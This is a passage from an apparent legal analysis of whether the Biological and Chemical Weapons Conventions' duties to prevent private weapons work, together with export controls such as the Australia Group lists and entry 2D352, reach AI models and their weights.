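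States must keep the items in Article I out of private hands, but nothing in Article IV limits their measures to those items. The 2011 text called on governments to protect agents and toxins in laboratories and in transit from unauthorised access. Hospitals, universities and vaccine makers lawfully hold most of those samples. UNODA's guide also treats oversight of legitimate but easily misused research as a measure under Article IV. If the article can require security for lawfully held samples, it can also require safeguards on lawful AI models.

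The word "necessary" limits the duty. If it meant "indispensable", a government could excuse almost any omission by pointing to some other safeguard. It could choose not to regulate AI models because DNA companies screen orders, then choose not to regulate DNA companies because police watch for terrorists. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave a more workable reading in its advisory opinion on deep-sea mining, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). The treaty in that case required "all measures necessary to ensure" that mining companies complied with its rules, and the tribunal took this to mean measures that are "reasonably appropriate".

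Even on that reading, a measure must help prevent biological weapons. Article IV gives a state no reason to act on a model that predicts crop yields. The promise in Article X not to hamper peaceful science also counts against controls that would burden thousands of researchers for a negligible gain in safety.

### A result or an effort?

Article IV contains two verbs that impose different obligations. To *prohibit* private weapons work, a state must have a law or other binding rule against it, and trying to adopt one is not enough.

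The duty to *prevent* is harder to interpret. If it also required a result, a state would break the treaty whenever someone on its territory secretly made a biological weapon, however well the police had done their job. The preamble's aim of excluding such weapons completely gives this reading some support. The text of Article IV weighs against it, since it requires states to take measures but not to guarantee success.

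The case law supports the second reading. Under the Genocide Convention, states "undertake to prevent" genocide, with no mention of measures. Even so, the International Court of Justice held in the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007) that this was a duty of conduct. A state must use "all means reasonably available" to it, but is not responsible merely because genocide happens. It would be odd to read the softer words of Article IV as a stricter promise. The Court warned that the duty to prevent varies with the wording of each treaty, so the judgment strongly supports this reading of the BWC but does not rule on it.

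The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea explained that treaties take this middle course because it would be unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by a private person, but unsatisfactory to excuse the state entirely on the ground that private conduct is not its own.

The Court also held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. Applied to Article IV, this would mean that a government could neglect its AI industry for years without a breach, as long as nobody used a model to develop a weapon. But the BWC may protect negligent states less than this, for two reasons. First, Article IV lists "development" among the things to prevent, so the breach could come when a private group starts work on an agent, well before an attack. Second, the duty is to *take measures*, which a state can fail to do even if nobody develops a weapon.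 In the 2011 text, the conference again called on parties that had not yet taken the necessary measures to do so, whether or not anyone had made a weapon there.

### What due diligence involves

Lawyers call this kind of duty due diligence. A bad outcome alone does not breach it; the state must have failed to take reasonable measures.

The *Bosnian Genocide* judgment shows how it works. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces massacred men and boys at Srebrenica. The government in Belgrade had close political, military and financial links with those forces. The Court did not find that Belgrade knew for certain that genocide was coming, so it did not hold Serbia complicit. It did find that Serbia had failed to prevent the killings, on the following reasoning:

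- The duty to act begins when a state learns of a serious risk, "or should normally have learned of" it.
- What a state must do depends on its capacity to influence the people concerned, which varies with distance, with its ties to them and with what the law allows it to do.
- A state cannot escape by proving that its efforts would have failed, because the efforts of several states together might have succeeded.

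Belgrade had influence, had reason to see the danger and did nothing. This standard requires much less knowledge than the standard for assistance, under which the state must know what the recipient is doing.

ITLOS added that due diligence is a "variable concept". Measures that were once good enough may fall short in light of new scientific knowledge, and riskier activities require more care. States must also act when the evidence is incomplete but there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

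The International Court of Justice brought these points together in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The law requires more of a state when harm is more probable or more serious. A state needs legislation, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement that cover both private and public operators. It must seek the scientific information it needs to judge the risk, and use readily available technology to reduce it. Richer and more capable states must do more. If a state lacks the means to obtain or act on the science, its failure to take preventive measures may not be a breach.

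The opinion concerns environmental harm, so it applies to Article IV only by analogy. The Court called the standard for climate change "stringent" partly because the science was beyond dispute, whereas experts still disagree about how much current AI models help a novice make weapons. However, the Court's formula includes severity as well as probability, and a pandemic that began with an engineered virus could be among the worst harms a private person could cause.

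Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, argue that due diligence already applies to AI under general international law, whatever treaties a state has joined. They rely on two customary rules. One, from the *Corfu Channel* case, forbids a state from knowingly letting others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The other, the no-harm principle, requires states to prevent significant harm across their borders, even when disaster is unlikely. If they are right, a country outside both weapons treaties would still have to supervise a dangerous AI developer. The first rule fits well when a state knows of a weapons plot on its territory. It is less certain that the second applies, because the International Law Commission limited its articles on transboundary harm to physical uses of territory with physical effects. Coco and Dias acknowledge this limit but cite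 state practice that extends the principle to some other kinds of harm. An engineered epidemic would count as a physical effect, but running a data centre is very different from the activities the Commission had in mind.

### What a host state would have to know

A state that hosts a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models) cannot easily claim to be unaware of the risk. By 2025, several companies had said they could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices make biological or chemical weapons. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* (Sofi, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advertised for a policy manager on chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, and that OpenAI sought a researcher on biological and chemical risks. These job openings suggest that the companies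 take the danger seriously. This is easily enough to count as a plausible indication of risk, though it does not prove that the models are dangerous.

The state's duty depends on how specific this knowledge is. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, the danger came from a known army near a known town. The risk from a public AI model usually comes from unknown users, so a closer comparison is deep-sea mining, where a state supervises a lawful industry that may cause harm. General knowledge of a risk calls for rules and supervision. If a company then tells the police that a particular customer is trying to make a pathogen more dangerous, the state must investigate that customer, even if it already has a well-drafted AI law.

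The Court also expects governments to seek out the information they need. Sofi points out that AI companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic, but seldom say whether the same models could help with a chemical attack. A host state that relied on published results would therefore know less about the risk relevant to the CWC than about the one relevant to the BWC, and should ask for the missing tests.

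The host state, where the developer is based, can influence the developer more than any other state can, because it can legislate, inspect and impose fines. A country whose residents only use the model over the internet has little influence over the developer, but it controls its own laboratories and DNA companies. The host state's influence over an open-weight model falls sharply after release, so a diligent government would have to act early.

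### Which measures are reasonable

INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) indicates what specialists consider feasible. INHR, a non-profit organisation, drew on meetings with Chinese, American, Russian and other experts, and bodies from China, the United States and Russia endorsed the recommendations. They come from private groups and bind no one, but they are still useful because, under the 2025 climate opinion, non-binding standards can inform what diligence requires. However, the Court was referring mainly to the decisions of treaty conferences and to recommended technical norms.

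There is a strong case that the duty includes **testing**. A state cannot judge whether a model needs safeguards without knowing what the model can do, and the Court treats risk assessment as a separate element of diligence. INHR wants governments to require tests for the most dangerous capabilities and to be able to run their own. It advises against checking the results in a laboratory where that could create a dangerous organism. Governments also need the power to act on a bad result, because testing alone does not prevent harm.

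The case for **incident reports** is almost as strong. In the *Pulp Mills* case (2010), the International Court of Justice said that due diligence includes vigilance in enforcing rules and monitoring private operators. A regulator is not monitoring developers well if it first learns of a thwarted misuse attempt from the press. Reporting also burdens a company much less than delaying a release.

**Access limits** are more contentious. INHR asks governments only to "consider" whether to restrict open weights, for example for models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. Due diligence probably doesn't require a general ban on open-weight models, given their peaceful uses and Article X. It could require a state to stop a particular release if tests showed that the model would seriously help someone make a pathogen and no other safeguard would contain the danger. Few governments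 would be comfortable making that decision based on today's tests, which measure what a model can explain better than what a novice can do with its help.

**DNA-order screening** doesn't depend on any theory about AI. It checks orders at the point where a design becomes physical, so it can catch a dangerous one whether the customer used a model, a textbook or a public database. The software already exists, and INHR proposes extending the rules to manufacturers of desktop machines that make DNA. Every state with a synthesis company needs to consider this duty, even if it has no AI industry. The standard of diligence also changes as weaknesses are found. Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that redesigned toxins could evade screening software, so a government that still accepted unpatched software would be relying on an outdated standard. Screening does not address chemical weapons or stolen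 cultures.

Coco and Dias propose a longer list of measures for AI in general, including impact assessments, independent audits, human oversight and regulation. They wrote mainly about facial recognition, autonomous weapons and other systems that may make bad decisions. Assessments and audits are also well suited to weapons risks, but human oversight is not, because it offers no protection when the person in control of the system wants the weapon.

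A state should not rely entirely on companies' promises. In February 2026, according to Sofi, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate. The company explained that one developer's restraint achieves little if its competitors carry on. That may well be correct, but the decision shows that voluntary measures can give way under competition. INHR suggests considering mandates where competition keeps good practice from spreading across the industry.

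### Is the duty too vague?

Critics can object that a duty to do whatever is reasonable has no definite content. A government cannot tell in advance whether it needs a licensing system, a testing institute or only a criminal statute, and rival states can always name another measure it should have taken. UNODA acknowledges that there is "no agreed checklist" of measures under Article IV, and ITLOS said that the content of due diligence "may not easily be described in precise terms".

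The objection is right about details such as computing thresholds and reporting deadlines, which can't be derived from the words "any necessary measures". An accusation that a state chose a slightly worse regulation than its neighbour would also fail. In the genocide case, the Court asked whether the state had "manifestly failed" to take measures within its power, a test that leaves governments considerable discretion.

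Although the upper limit of this duty is unclear, a state that hosts a frontier developer would clearly fall below the minimum if it had no criminal law against private biological weapons, made no attempt to learn what the models could do and gave no official the power to respond to a warning. Governments can largely choose how far to go between this minimum and a full licensing system. The BWC's parties could narrow that choice by agreeing on a list of measures, as they have partly done for laboratory security.

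The CWC offers a little more structure because, as the OPCW explains, Article VII requires each party to have a National Authority that deals with the organisation and with other parties. National Authorities already deal with private chemical companies. A government could ask its National Authority to speak to AI developers too, without waiting for a new treaty.

### Do AI safety laws count as treaty practice?

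Several jurisdictions now regulate frontier developers. The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives that law's reporting deadlines and revenue threshold.

| | European Union | California | New York |
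|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Large frontier developers | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Evaluate models; assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |

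California's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help in creating chemical or biological weapons, and the recitals of the EU's Act mention lower barriers to developing such weapons. Sofi therefore goes too far in arguing that none of these laws specifically addresses the weapons tests that companies now run. Sofi is right that the OPCW cannot compel a private company to submit its tests, but the CWC's parties can, and Article VII obliges them to use their laws against private weapons work.

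A law of this kind could show what governments think Article IV or Article VII requires, but only if they adopted it in applying the treaty. Many governments would regulate dangerous AI models even if neither convention existed. The EU adopted the AI Act under its powers over the internal market and data protection. It is not a party to either convention, though its member states are. California's statute counts as conduct of the United States under international law, but the state legislature does not speak for the country on what a weapons treaty means. By contrast, the Hong Kong bill's drafters tied its clause on acts abroad directly to the CWC.

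Governments have regular opportunities to make such a connection. The BWC's parties have agreed to exchange information each year on the laws that implement their obligations, and CWC parties must tell the OPCW what measures they have taken. If an EU member listed the AI Act in its BWC return, that would be good evidence that it believes "necessary measures" include supervising AI models. Similar entries from many parties, with no objection from the rest, could begin to establish a shared reading of Article IV. But they would not show that a model is a banned item, since a state can supervise lawful items to prevent unlawful acts.

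Even without any such link, the laws are evidence of what is feasible. Once California requires incident reports from the largest developers, another host state will find it harder to claim that such reports are an unreasonable burden. This argument is stronger for reporting and published frameworks, which companies can manage easily, than for limits on release, which these laws mostly leave to the developers.

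A government may have good reasons not to present its AI law as treaty implementation. If it told the other parties that Article IV required the law, they could call a later repeal a breach.

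## Do export controls on software and technology reach AI models?

Governments openly tie their export controls to the two weapons treaties, but seldom do so with their AI laws. Unlike the treaties' bans, these controls explicitly cover software and know-how. An exporter needs a licence for any item on a control list, even when the buyer's purpose is peaceful.

The main international list of biological equipment and software does not mention AI models. A model therefore needs a licence only if it fits an entry that governments wrote for something else, if a country has added its own rule, or if the exporter learns that the model is intended for weapons use.

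### An informal group with influential lists

Many national lists follow those of the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that harmonises export controls on items useful for chemical and biological weapons. According to Wong's *40th Anniversary of the Australia Group* (2025), a statement by Australia's foreign minister, Australia called the first meeting in 1985 after Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. The group has grown from 15 members to 42 countries and the European Union, and its newest member, India, joined in 2018 (Australia Group joint statement, 2025). China, Russia and Iran are not members.

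The Australia Group's lists are not treaty law. Its *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) leave a blank for each member government's name and describe every decision on a transfer as that government's "sole and sovereign judgment". A member that ignored the guidelines would not breach the BWC for that reason alone, but it would still have duties under Article III and under Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires all states to control exports of related materials, equipment and technology. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), a paper for SIPRI, describes the lists as technical guidance that supplements those duties.

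A listing binds exporters only once a government writes it into its own law. In the EU, the Commission replaces the annex that lists controlled items, and the new annex applies directly in every member state. The current annex took effect on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the software vendor AEB. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amends its Commerce Control List.

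Some governments adopt the group's changes much faster than others. The United States took two months to adopt a software control that the group finalised in August 2021. Britain expected the group's 2025 changes to take effect there only in early December 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026). Until all members have adopted a change, an exporter may need a licence in one member country and not in another.

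### What the lists mean by "technology" and "software"

The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) defines its main terms:

- "Technology" is specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product. It can take the form of technical data, such as plans and formulae, or of technical assistance, such as training and consulting.
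- "Software" is a collection of programs, and a program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute.
- "Development" covers all stages before production, including "design research", "design data" and the assembly of prototypes.
- "Production" covers manufacture, assembly, testing, quality assurance and similar phases.

This definition of "development" plainly includes work on a computer. It only weakly supports the broad reading of "develop" in the BWC and CWC, because the group wrote it to tell exporters which information needs a licence, and most parties to the treaties had no part in writing it.

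Information counts as controlled technology only if it is directly associated with a listed pathogen, toxin or piece of equipment, so general information about biology is not controlled. The EU similarly limits its controls to technology "required" for the development, production or use of listed goods.

AI weights do not clearly fit these definitions. A file of weights contains numbers rather than instructions, so it is not obviously a program, although a computer needs both the weights and some code to run the model. A large language model is also not specific information about any product. The group's examples of technical data do include "models" and "tables", but these are listed with blueprints, diagrams and engineering designs, which suggests that "models" means models of a particular product.

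### Published information and basic research

The group's controls on technology exempt basic scientific research, anything already in the public domain, and the few details a patent applicant has to disclose. Technology or software is "in the public domain" if someone has made it available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and copyright doesn't count as such a restriction. Basic scientific research is work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, and not primarily for a practical aim.

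The exemptions for software are slightly different. Software is exempt if it is in the public domain, or if a company sells it from stock to any retail customer and the user can install it without substantial help. Unlike technology, software has no exemption for basic research. It therefore matters whether weights are classified as software or technology. A university that wants to send unpublished weights to a foreign colleague would prefer them to be classified as technology, because it could then argue that it is doing basic research. A company that sells its model to anyone would prefer them to be classified as software.

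Both exemptions are narrower than scientists tend to assume. In 2012 the Dutch government told the virologist Ron Fouchier that he needed an export licence to publish work on how H5N1 bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets. He obtained one, but his institution challenged the requirement. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, finding that the work had a practical aim and that its results were not yet in the public domain. An appeal court set the judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, leaving open whether the exemptions applied.

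The dispute was about timing, because information enters the public domain when someone publishes it, but an author who sends a manuscript to a foreign journal exports it before then. American rules largely avoid this problem by treating the act of publishing unclassified technology as releasing it from control.

### From genetic material to design software

The lists have moved closer to data in stages. They first covered genetic elements of dangerous organisms as well as the organisms themselves. In March 2022 the group clarified that this control includes any gene or translated product (such as a protein) specific to a listed virus. The earlier wording had referred only to the risk from the nucleic acid sequence (Federal Register, 2023).

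Even the newest version of the group's list, *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026), covers physical material. Its examples of genetic elements include chromosomes, genomes, plasmids and vectors, including those "chemically synthesized in whole or in part". The other examples are all physical, so "genome" here means the material and not the sequence data. A sequence file could be controlled only as technology for making a listed item. The published genome of a listed virus is exempt because it is in the public domain, but an unpublished sequence for a more transmissible version might not be exempt.

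The group also controls machines that make DNA and RNA. Its *Control List of Dual-use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2022) covered automated synthesisers designed to produce strands longer than 1,500 bases with a low error rate. By October 2025 the group had lowered the threshold to 500 bases and dropped the error-rate condition, so the entry now also covers less capable machines.

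The entry closest to AI, added in 2021, covers software designed for these synthesisers that is "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data". The EU and the United States both number it 2D352. BIS acknowledged that such software has substantial civilian benefits but said people could misuse it for biological weapons.

An exporter needs a licence under this entry only if the software is both designed for a controlled synthesiser and able to design and build genetic elements, as the law-firm blog International Trade Insights' *BIS imposes new export restrictions on software for biological equipment* (2021) points out. The United States also controls the technology for developing such software, possibly including proprietary algorithms, according to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce expands export controls related to certain life sciences software*.

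### Does any entry fit an AI model?

| Item | Software entry 2D352 | Technology controls |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone biological design tool | No, because nobody designed it for a synthesiser | Usually no |
| Design model built into a controlled synthesiser's software | Probably yes | In the US, yes for technology needed to develop the software |
| General-purpose AI model | No | No |
| Weights sent without any code | Doubtful, even for a model that works with a synthesiser | Arguable for a model specialised in a listed agent |
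| Unpublished instructions for making a listed toxin, written by a model | No | Probably yes, if they go abroad |

A genome language model can design a genetic element but can't build one, and it doesn't depend on a particular machine. If a synthesiser's maker includes the model in the machine's control software, the resulting product can do both, so the entry could cover that product, though not other copies of the model. If a programmer writes a connector that lets a general-purpose AI agent run a synthesiser, the entry is more likely to cover the connector than the agent.

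Protein design tools are further outside the controls. The group lists larger automated peptide synthesisers but not their software, and it controls software only where the list specifically includes it. A program designed to invent toxic peptides and send the designs to such a machine would therefore fall outside the software controls, though comparable software for DNA might be covered.

A model specialised in a listed virus is the hardest item to classify. Its developer might have trained it on unpublished experiments to predict which changes would help the virus evade immunity. The list covers both natural and modified forms of the virus, so a regulator could argue that the weights contain information needed to develop a listed agent. The developer could reply that the weights are a means of producing specific information, rather than the information itself. The developer probably has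 the better argument if the model answers many kinds of questions, but the regulator probably does if the model does little except propose versions of a single listed agent.

A model's answer can fall under the controls even when the model does not. Detailed instructions for making ricin, for example, are technical data if they contain something that isn't already public, even if software wrote them. An answer that only repeats a textbook is exempt. The definitions don't make clear whether the exemption also covers an answer that combines dozens of public papers into a workable plan that isn't itself public.

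### Catch-all controls

Governments expect lists to miss things, so they also use catch-all controls, which cover unlisted items that someone wants for a weapon. Under the group's guidelines, an exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted item if its government says the item may be meant for chemical or biological weapons activities. An exporter that already knows of such a purpose must notify the government, which then decides whether to require a licence.

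A catch-all control could cover any kind of AI model, because it depends on the customer and not on the product. It resembles the general purpose criterion in the treaties, but it doesn't require the item to belong to a class such as "toxic chemical". It also applies to private companies, which the treaties' bans on assistance do not bind directly.

The weakness is that the exporter or the government has to know or suspect something. Some places require less than the guidelines do. In the Belgian regions of Flanders and Wallonia, grounds for suspicion are enough, according to a compilation in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). But a company that sells a model to thousands of customers will know little about most of them.

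Members also cooperate less closely on catch-all cases. If one member refuses a licence for a listed item, the others have agreed to consult it before approving an essentially identical sale. This "no undercut" policy doesn't cover refusals under catch-all rules, and the guidelines only encourage members to share information about those. If one country refused to let a weapons programme have a biological model, the programme could therefore try a supplier in another country, whose government might not know of the refusal.

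### What the Australia Group has said about AI

At its July 2025 plenary in Sydney, the Australia Group discussed emerging technology, including AI, and noted "both its benefits and risks", according to the chair's statement (Australia Group 2025). The statement from the June 2026 plenary in Paris uses the same phrase (Australia Group 2026). Neither statement announces a control on AI models or explains how existing control list entries apply to them.

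Members agreed in Sydney to update the lists and add new items. The equipment list dated 1 October 2025 has no entry for AI models, and neither does its short annex of items that members should raise with industry without requiring licences, such as small fermenters and agricultural drones. Adding design tools to that annex would be a modest first step. Companies would learn what to watch for, and researchers would still be free to share the tools.

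Both statements also stress controls on intangible transfers, meaning transfers of software or know-how without any shipment of goods. Smith and colleagues report that advances in the life sciences have increased the volume of transfers subject to export controls, particularly transfers of software and technology.

### Two American rules of January 2025

The United States went beyond the group's lists in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. One rule controlled certain advanced laboratory instruments, including high-parameter flow cytometers, which measure many features of individual cells, and some mass spectrometers used to study proteins. BIS was concerned partly because the instruments produce large amounts of high-quality biological data, which developers could use to train AI models and biological design tools. The rule did not restrict the data or the models themselves.

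The other rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, controlled weights directly. It created entry 4E091 for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, but exempted models whose weights were published. The E means that BIS classified the weights as technology, not software.

The laboratory rule took effect in January 2025. In May, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the diffusion framework, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and told officials not to enforce it. The administration argued that the framework would stifle innovation and damage relations with other countries. The announcement did not cover the laboratory rule.

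The framework would have been a poor biological control because it selected models by the computing power used to train them, and most biological design tools, including those trained on the most sensitive data, use far less. But it shows that a government can control weights by adding an entry for them to its control list. It also suggests that American officials did not think existing entries covered weights, though they may only have wanted to remove doubt.

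### The EU and China

The EU's dual-use regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), covers software and technology as well as goods. Its recitals call for control of electronic transmissions to destinations outside the Union, and suggest general licences or agreed interpretations for transfers to the cloud. The regulation also controls technical assistance, including advice and training by electronic means, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *The new EU dual-use regulation enters into force* explains.

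The EU's November 2026 update implements decisions that the Australia Group and other supplier groups made in 2025. The main additions that AEB lists concern semiconductors, electronics, materials, information security and aerospace, not biological AI. The EU's approach to biological AI models therefore still depends on the older software entry, the technology controls and the catch-all.

China describes dual-use items more broadly, as "goods, technologies, or services" with both civilian and military uses, according to Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026). "Services" could include an AI model that customers use over the internet, since the developer sells access and keeps the model. China's 2020 export control law also has a catch-all provision, which applies when an exporter knows or should know that an unlisted item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

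China has long controlled the same general kinds of biological items as the Australia Group. An older Chinese list, reproduced in China Daily's *Regulations on Export Control of Dual-Use Biological Agents and Related Equipment* (2015), includes pathogens, genetic elements and equipment for encapsulating live microbes. But China also uses export controls for other purposes. In July 2026, after the EU sanctioned 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong, China barred exports of dual-use items to 14 European entities and forbade people abroad to pass on items of Chinese origin to them. If governments extend such controls to AI models, they may use the controls in trade disputes as well as to prevent weapons development.

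### Remote access and cloud laboratories

Export rules first covered goods that cross a border, and governments later extended them to files sent across one. Remote access is harder to cover under these rules because the model stays on a server in the developer's country. A foreign customer sends a request, the server runs the model, and only the answer goes abroad.

The Australia Group defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission of a controlled item out of the country, so letting a foreigner use software on a domestic server doesn't export the software. The EU's definition is wider and includes making software or technology available in electronic form to people outside the Union. A regulator could apply that wording to giving a customer abroad a login. The developer could answer that it makes only the software's results available, not the software. BIS took a similar view of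 cloud computing in 2009, when it advised that a company doesn't export software or technology by providing computing capacity over the internet.

A model's answers are a separate matter, since a file containing controlled technology is an export whether a person or a model wrote it. Regular expert help from a model may also count as technical assistance by the company that runs it. The list's examples of such assistance, including instruction and consulting services, are traditionally done by people, but they don't exclude help through software.

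A cloud laboratory creates a similar gap for equipment. Suppose a government refuses to license the sale of a DNA synthesiser to a foreign institute. The institute could rent time on the same kind of machine in the country that refused the licence, and the machine would never cross a border. If the laboratory posts the finished DNA to the institute, the ordinary controls on genetic elements apply. If it tests the DNA and sends back only the results, the government has to show that the results are controlled technology or use its catch-all powers.

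The digital logs that could help treaty inspectors could also help export authorities, but Smith and colleagues warn that the difficulty is now interpreting laboratory records rather than obtaining them. Authorities would need staff or software able to recognise a suspicious series of experiments among thousands of ordinary ones.

### One model, three routes

Suppose a European company develops an AI system that designs genetic elements and operates an export-controlled synthesiser to build them. The system fits entry 2D352 as closely as any AI product could. A research hospital outside the EU wants to use it for gene therapy.

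If the company **sells the system under a private licence** and sends the hospital the weights and code, it is exporting listed software and needs authorisation. The hospital's good reputation should make approval easy, but the company must still apply. The retail exemption doesn't apply, because the company negotiates each sale and helps customers install the system. The software isn't in the public domain either, because the contract forbids the hospital from sharing it.

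If the company **offers remote access**, it keeps the software and the hospital receives only designs. Whether the access is an export depends on how the authorities interpret "making available". The designs need a licence only if they contain controlled technology, which is unlikely for gene therapy. The company can also see how the hospital uses the system. If a user asks for changes to a listed virus that have no medical purpose, the company may acquire the knowledge that triggers a catch-all control, and it can still close the account.

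If the company **releases everything openly**, anyone may copy the system and pass it on, so the software is in the public domain and the listed control no longer applies. Both the hospital and a weapons programme can then download it without a licence. Under the Dutch court's 2013 reasoning, the company might have needed a licence for the first upload, but authorities can seldom intervene before a release, and people who download the system afterwards can share it freely.

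A private sale to a reputable hospital can require a licence even when a release to the whole world would not. Exempting public releases made sense for textbooks and journal articles, because a licence can't keep secret what is already in libraries and scientists need to publish. It makes less sense for a new model, because the release itself gives others the capability.

The exemption can put a cautious company at a disadvantage. If the company shares the system only with vetted laboratories and forbids them to pass it on, the system stays subject to export controls because its further dissemination is restricted. Removing those conditions makes it exempt. A licence that allows copying but prohibits military use is a less clear case, because it restricts how people use the files but does not clearly restrict sharing them.

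Catch-all rules may not close this gap. American rules generally exclude published software from export controls altogether, including the catch-all. In the EU, the public domain exemptions appear in the notes to the control list, so one could argue that they don't limit the separate catch-all for unlisted items. Even then, the catch-all might not apply, because a company that publishes for everyone usually knows of no particular weapons programme. A government that wants to stop a dangerous open release would do better to use a law on the release of models than export controls. It could justify such a law under its duty to prevent private weapons work.

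### The quarrel over peaceful exchange

Governments outside the Australia Group have long objected that its controls contradict the promises of scientific exchange in BWC Article X and CWC Article XI. The legal case is stronger under the CWC, because Article XI limits restrictions on peaceful trade and also forbids parties to use the treaty as grounds for measures it doesn't provide for or permit. Critics argue that a state that has accepted the treaty's declarations and inspections should not face a second set of conditions, written by a group it didn't choose and may not be able to join.

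The group's members reply that the controls help them keep their treaty promises. They cannot be sure that they aren't supplying a weapons programme unless they check where sensitive items go. In a brochure, the Australia Group (2007) adds that its members want to expand peaceful trade and that they publish their licensing measures. In 2026 the members argued that effective controls provide the trust that makes trade in sensitive items possible.

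The members are right that the treaties allow export controls. Article III of the BWC would be difficult to carry out without them, and the BWC's parties have called for effective ones. But this justifies having a licensing system without justifying every refusal. In the guidelines, the members promise not to impede trade or cooperation that "could not contribute" to weapons activities, but almost any useful biological model *could* contribute. The guidelines' test for refusing a listed item is closer to the treaties, since it requires an intended weapons use or a significant risk of diversion.

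AI would intensify the dispute because few countries can train an advanced biological model, whereas a country that can't buy a fermenter from one supplier may be able to build its own. If the main developers' governments required licences for such models and refused them mostly to poorer states, the complaint under Article X would be hard to dismiss. The members could answer it better with figures on how many licences they grant and refuse, and to whom. The EU's annual report on its export controls includes licensing information, although governments may withhold details that are commercially confidential or affect national security.
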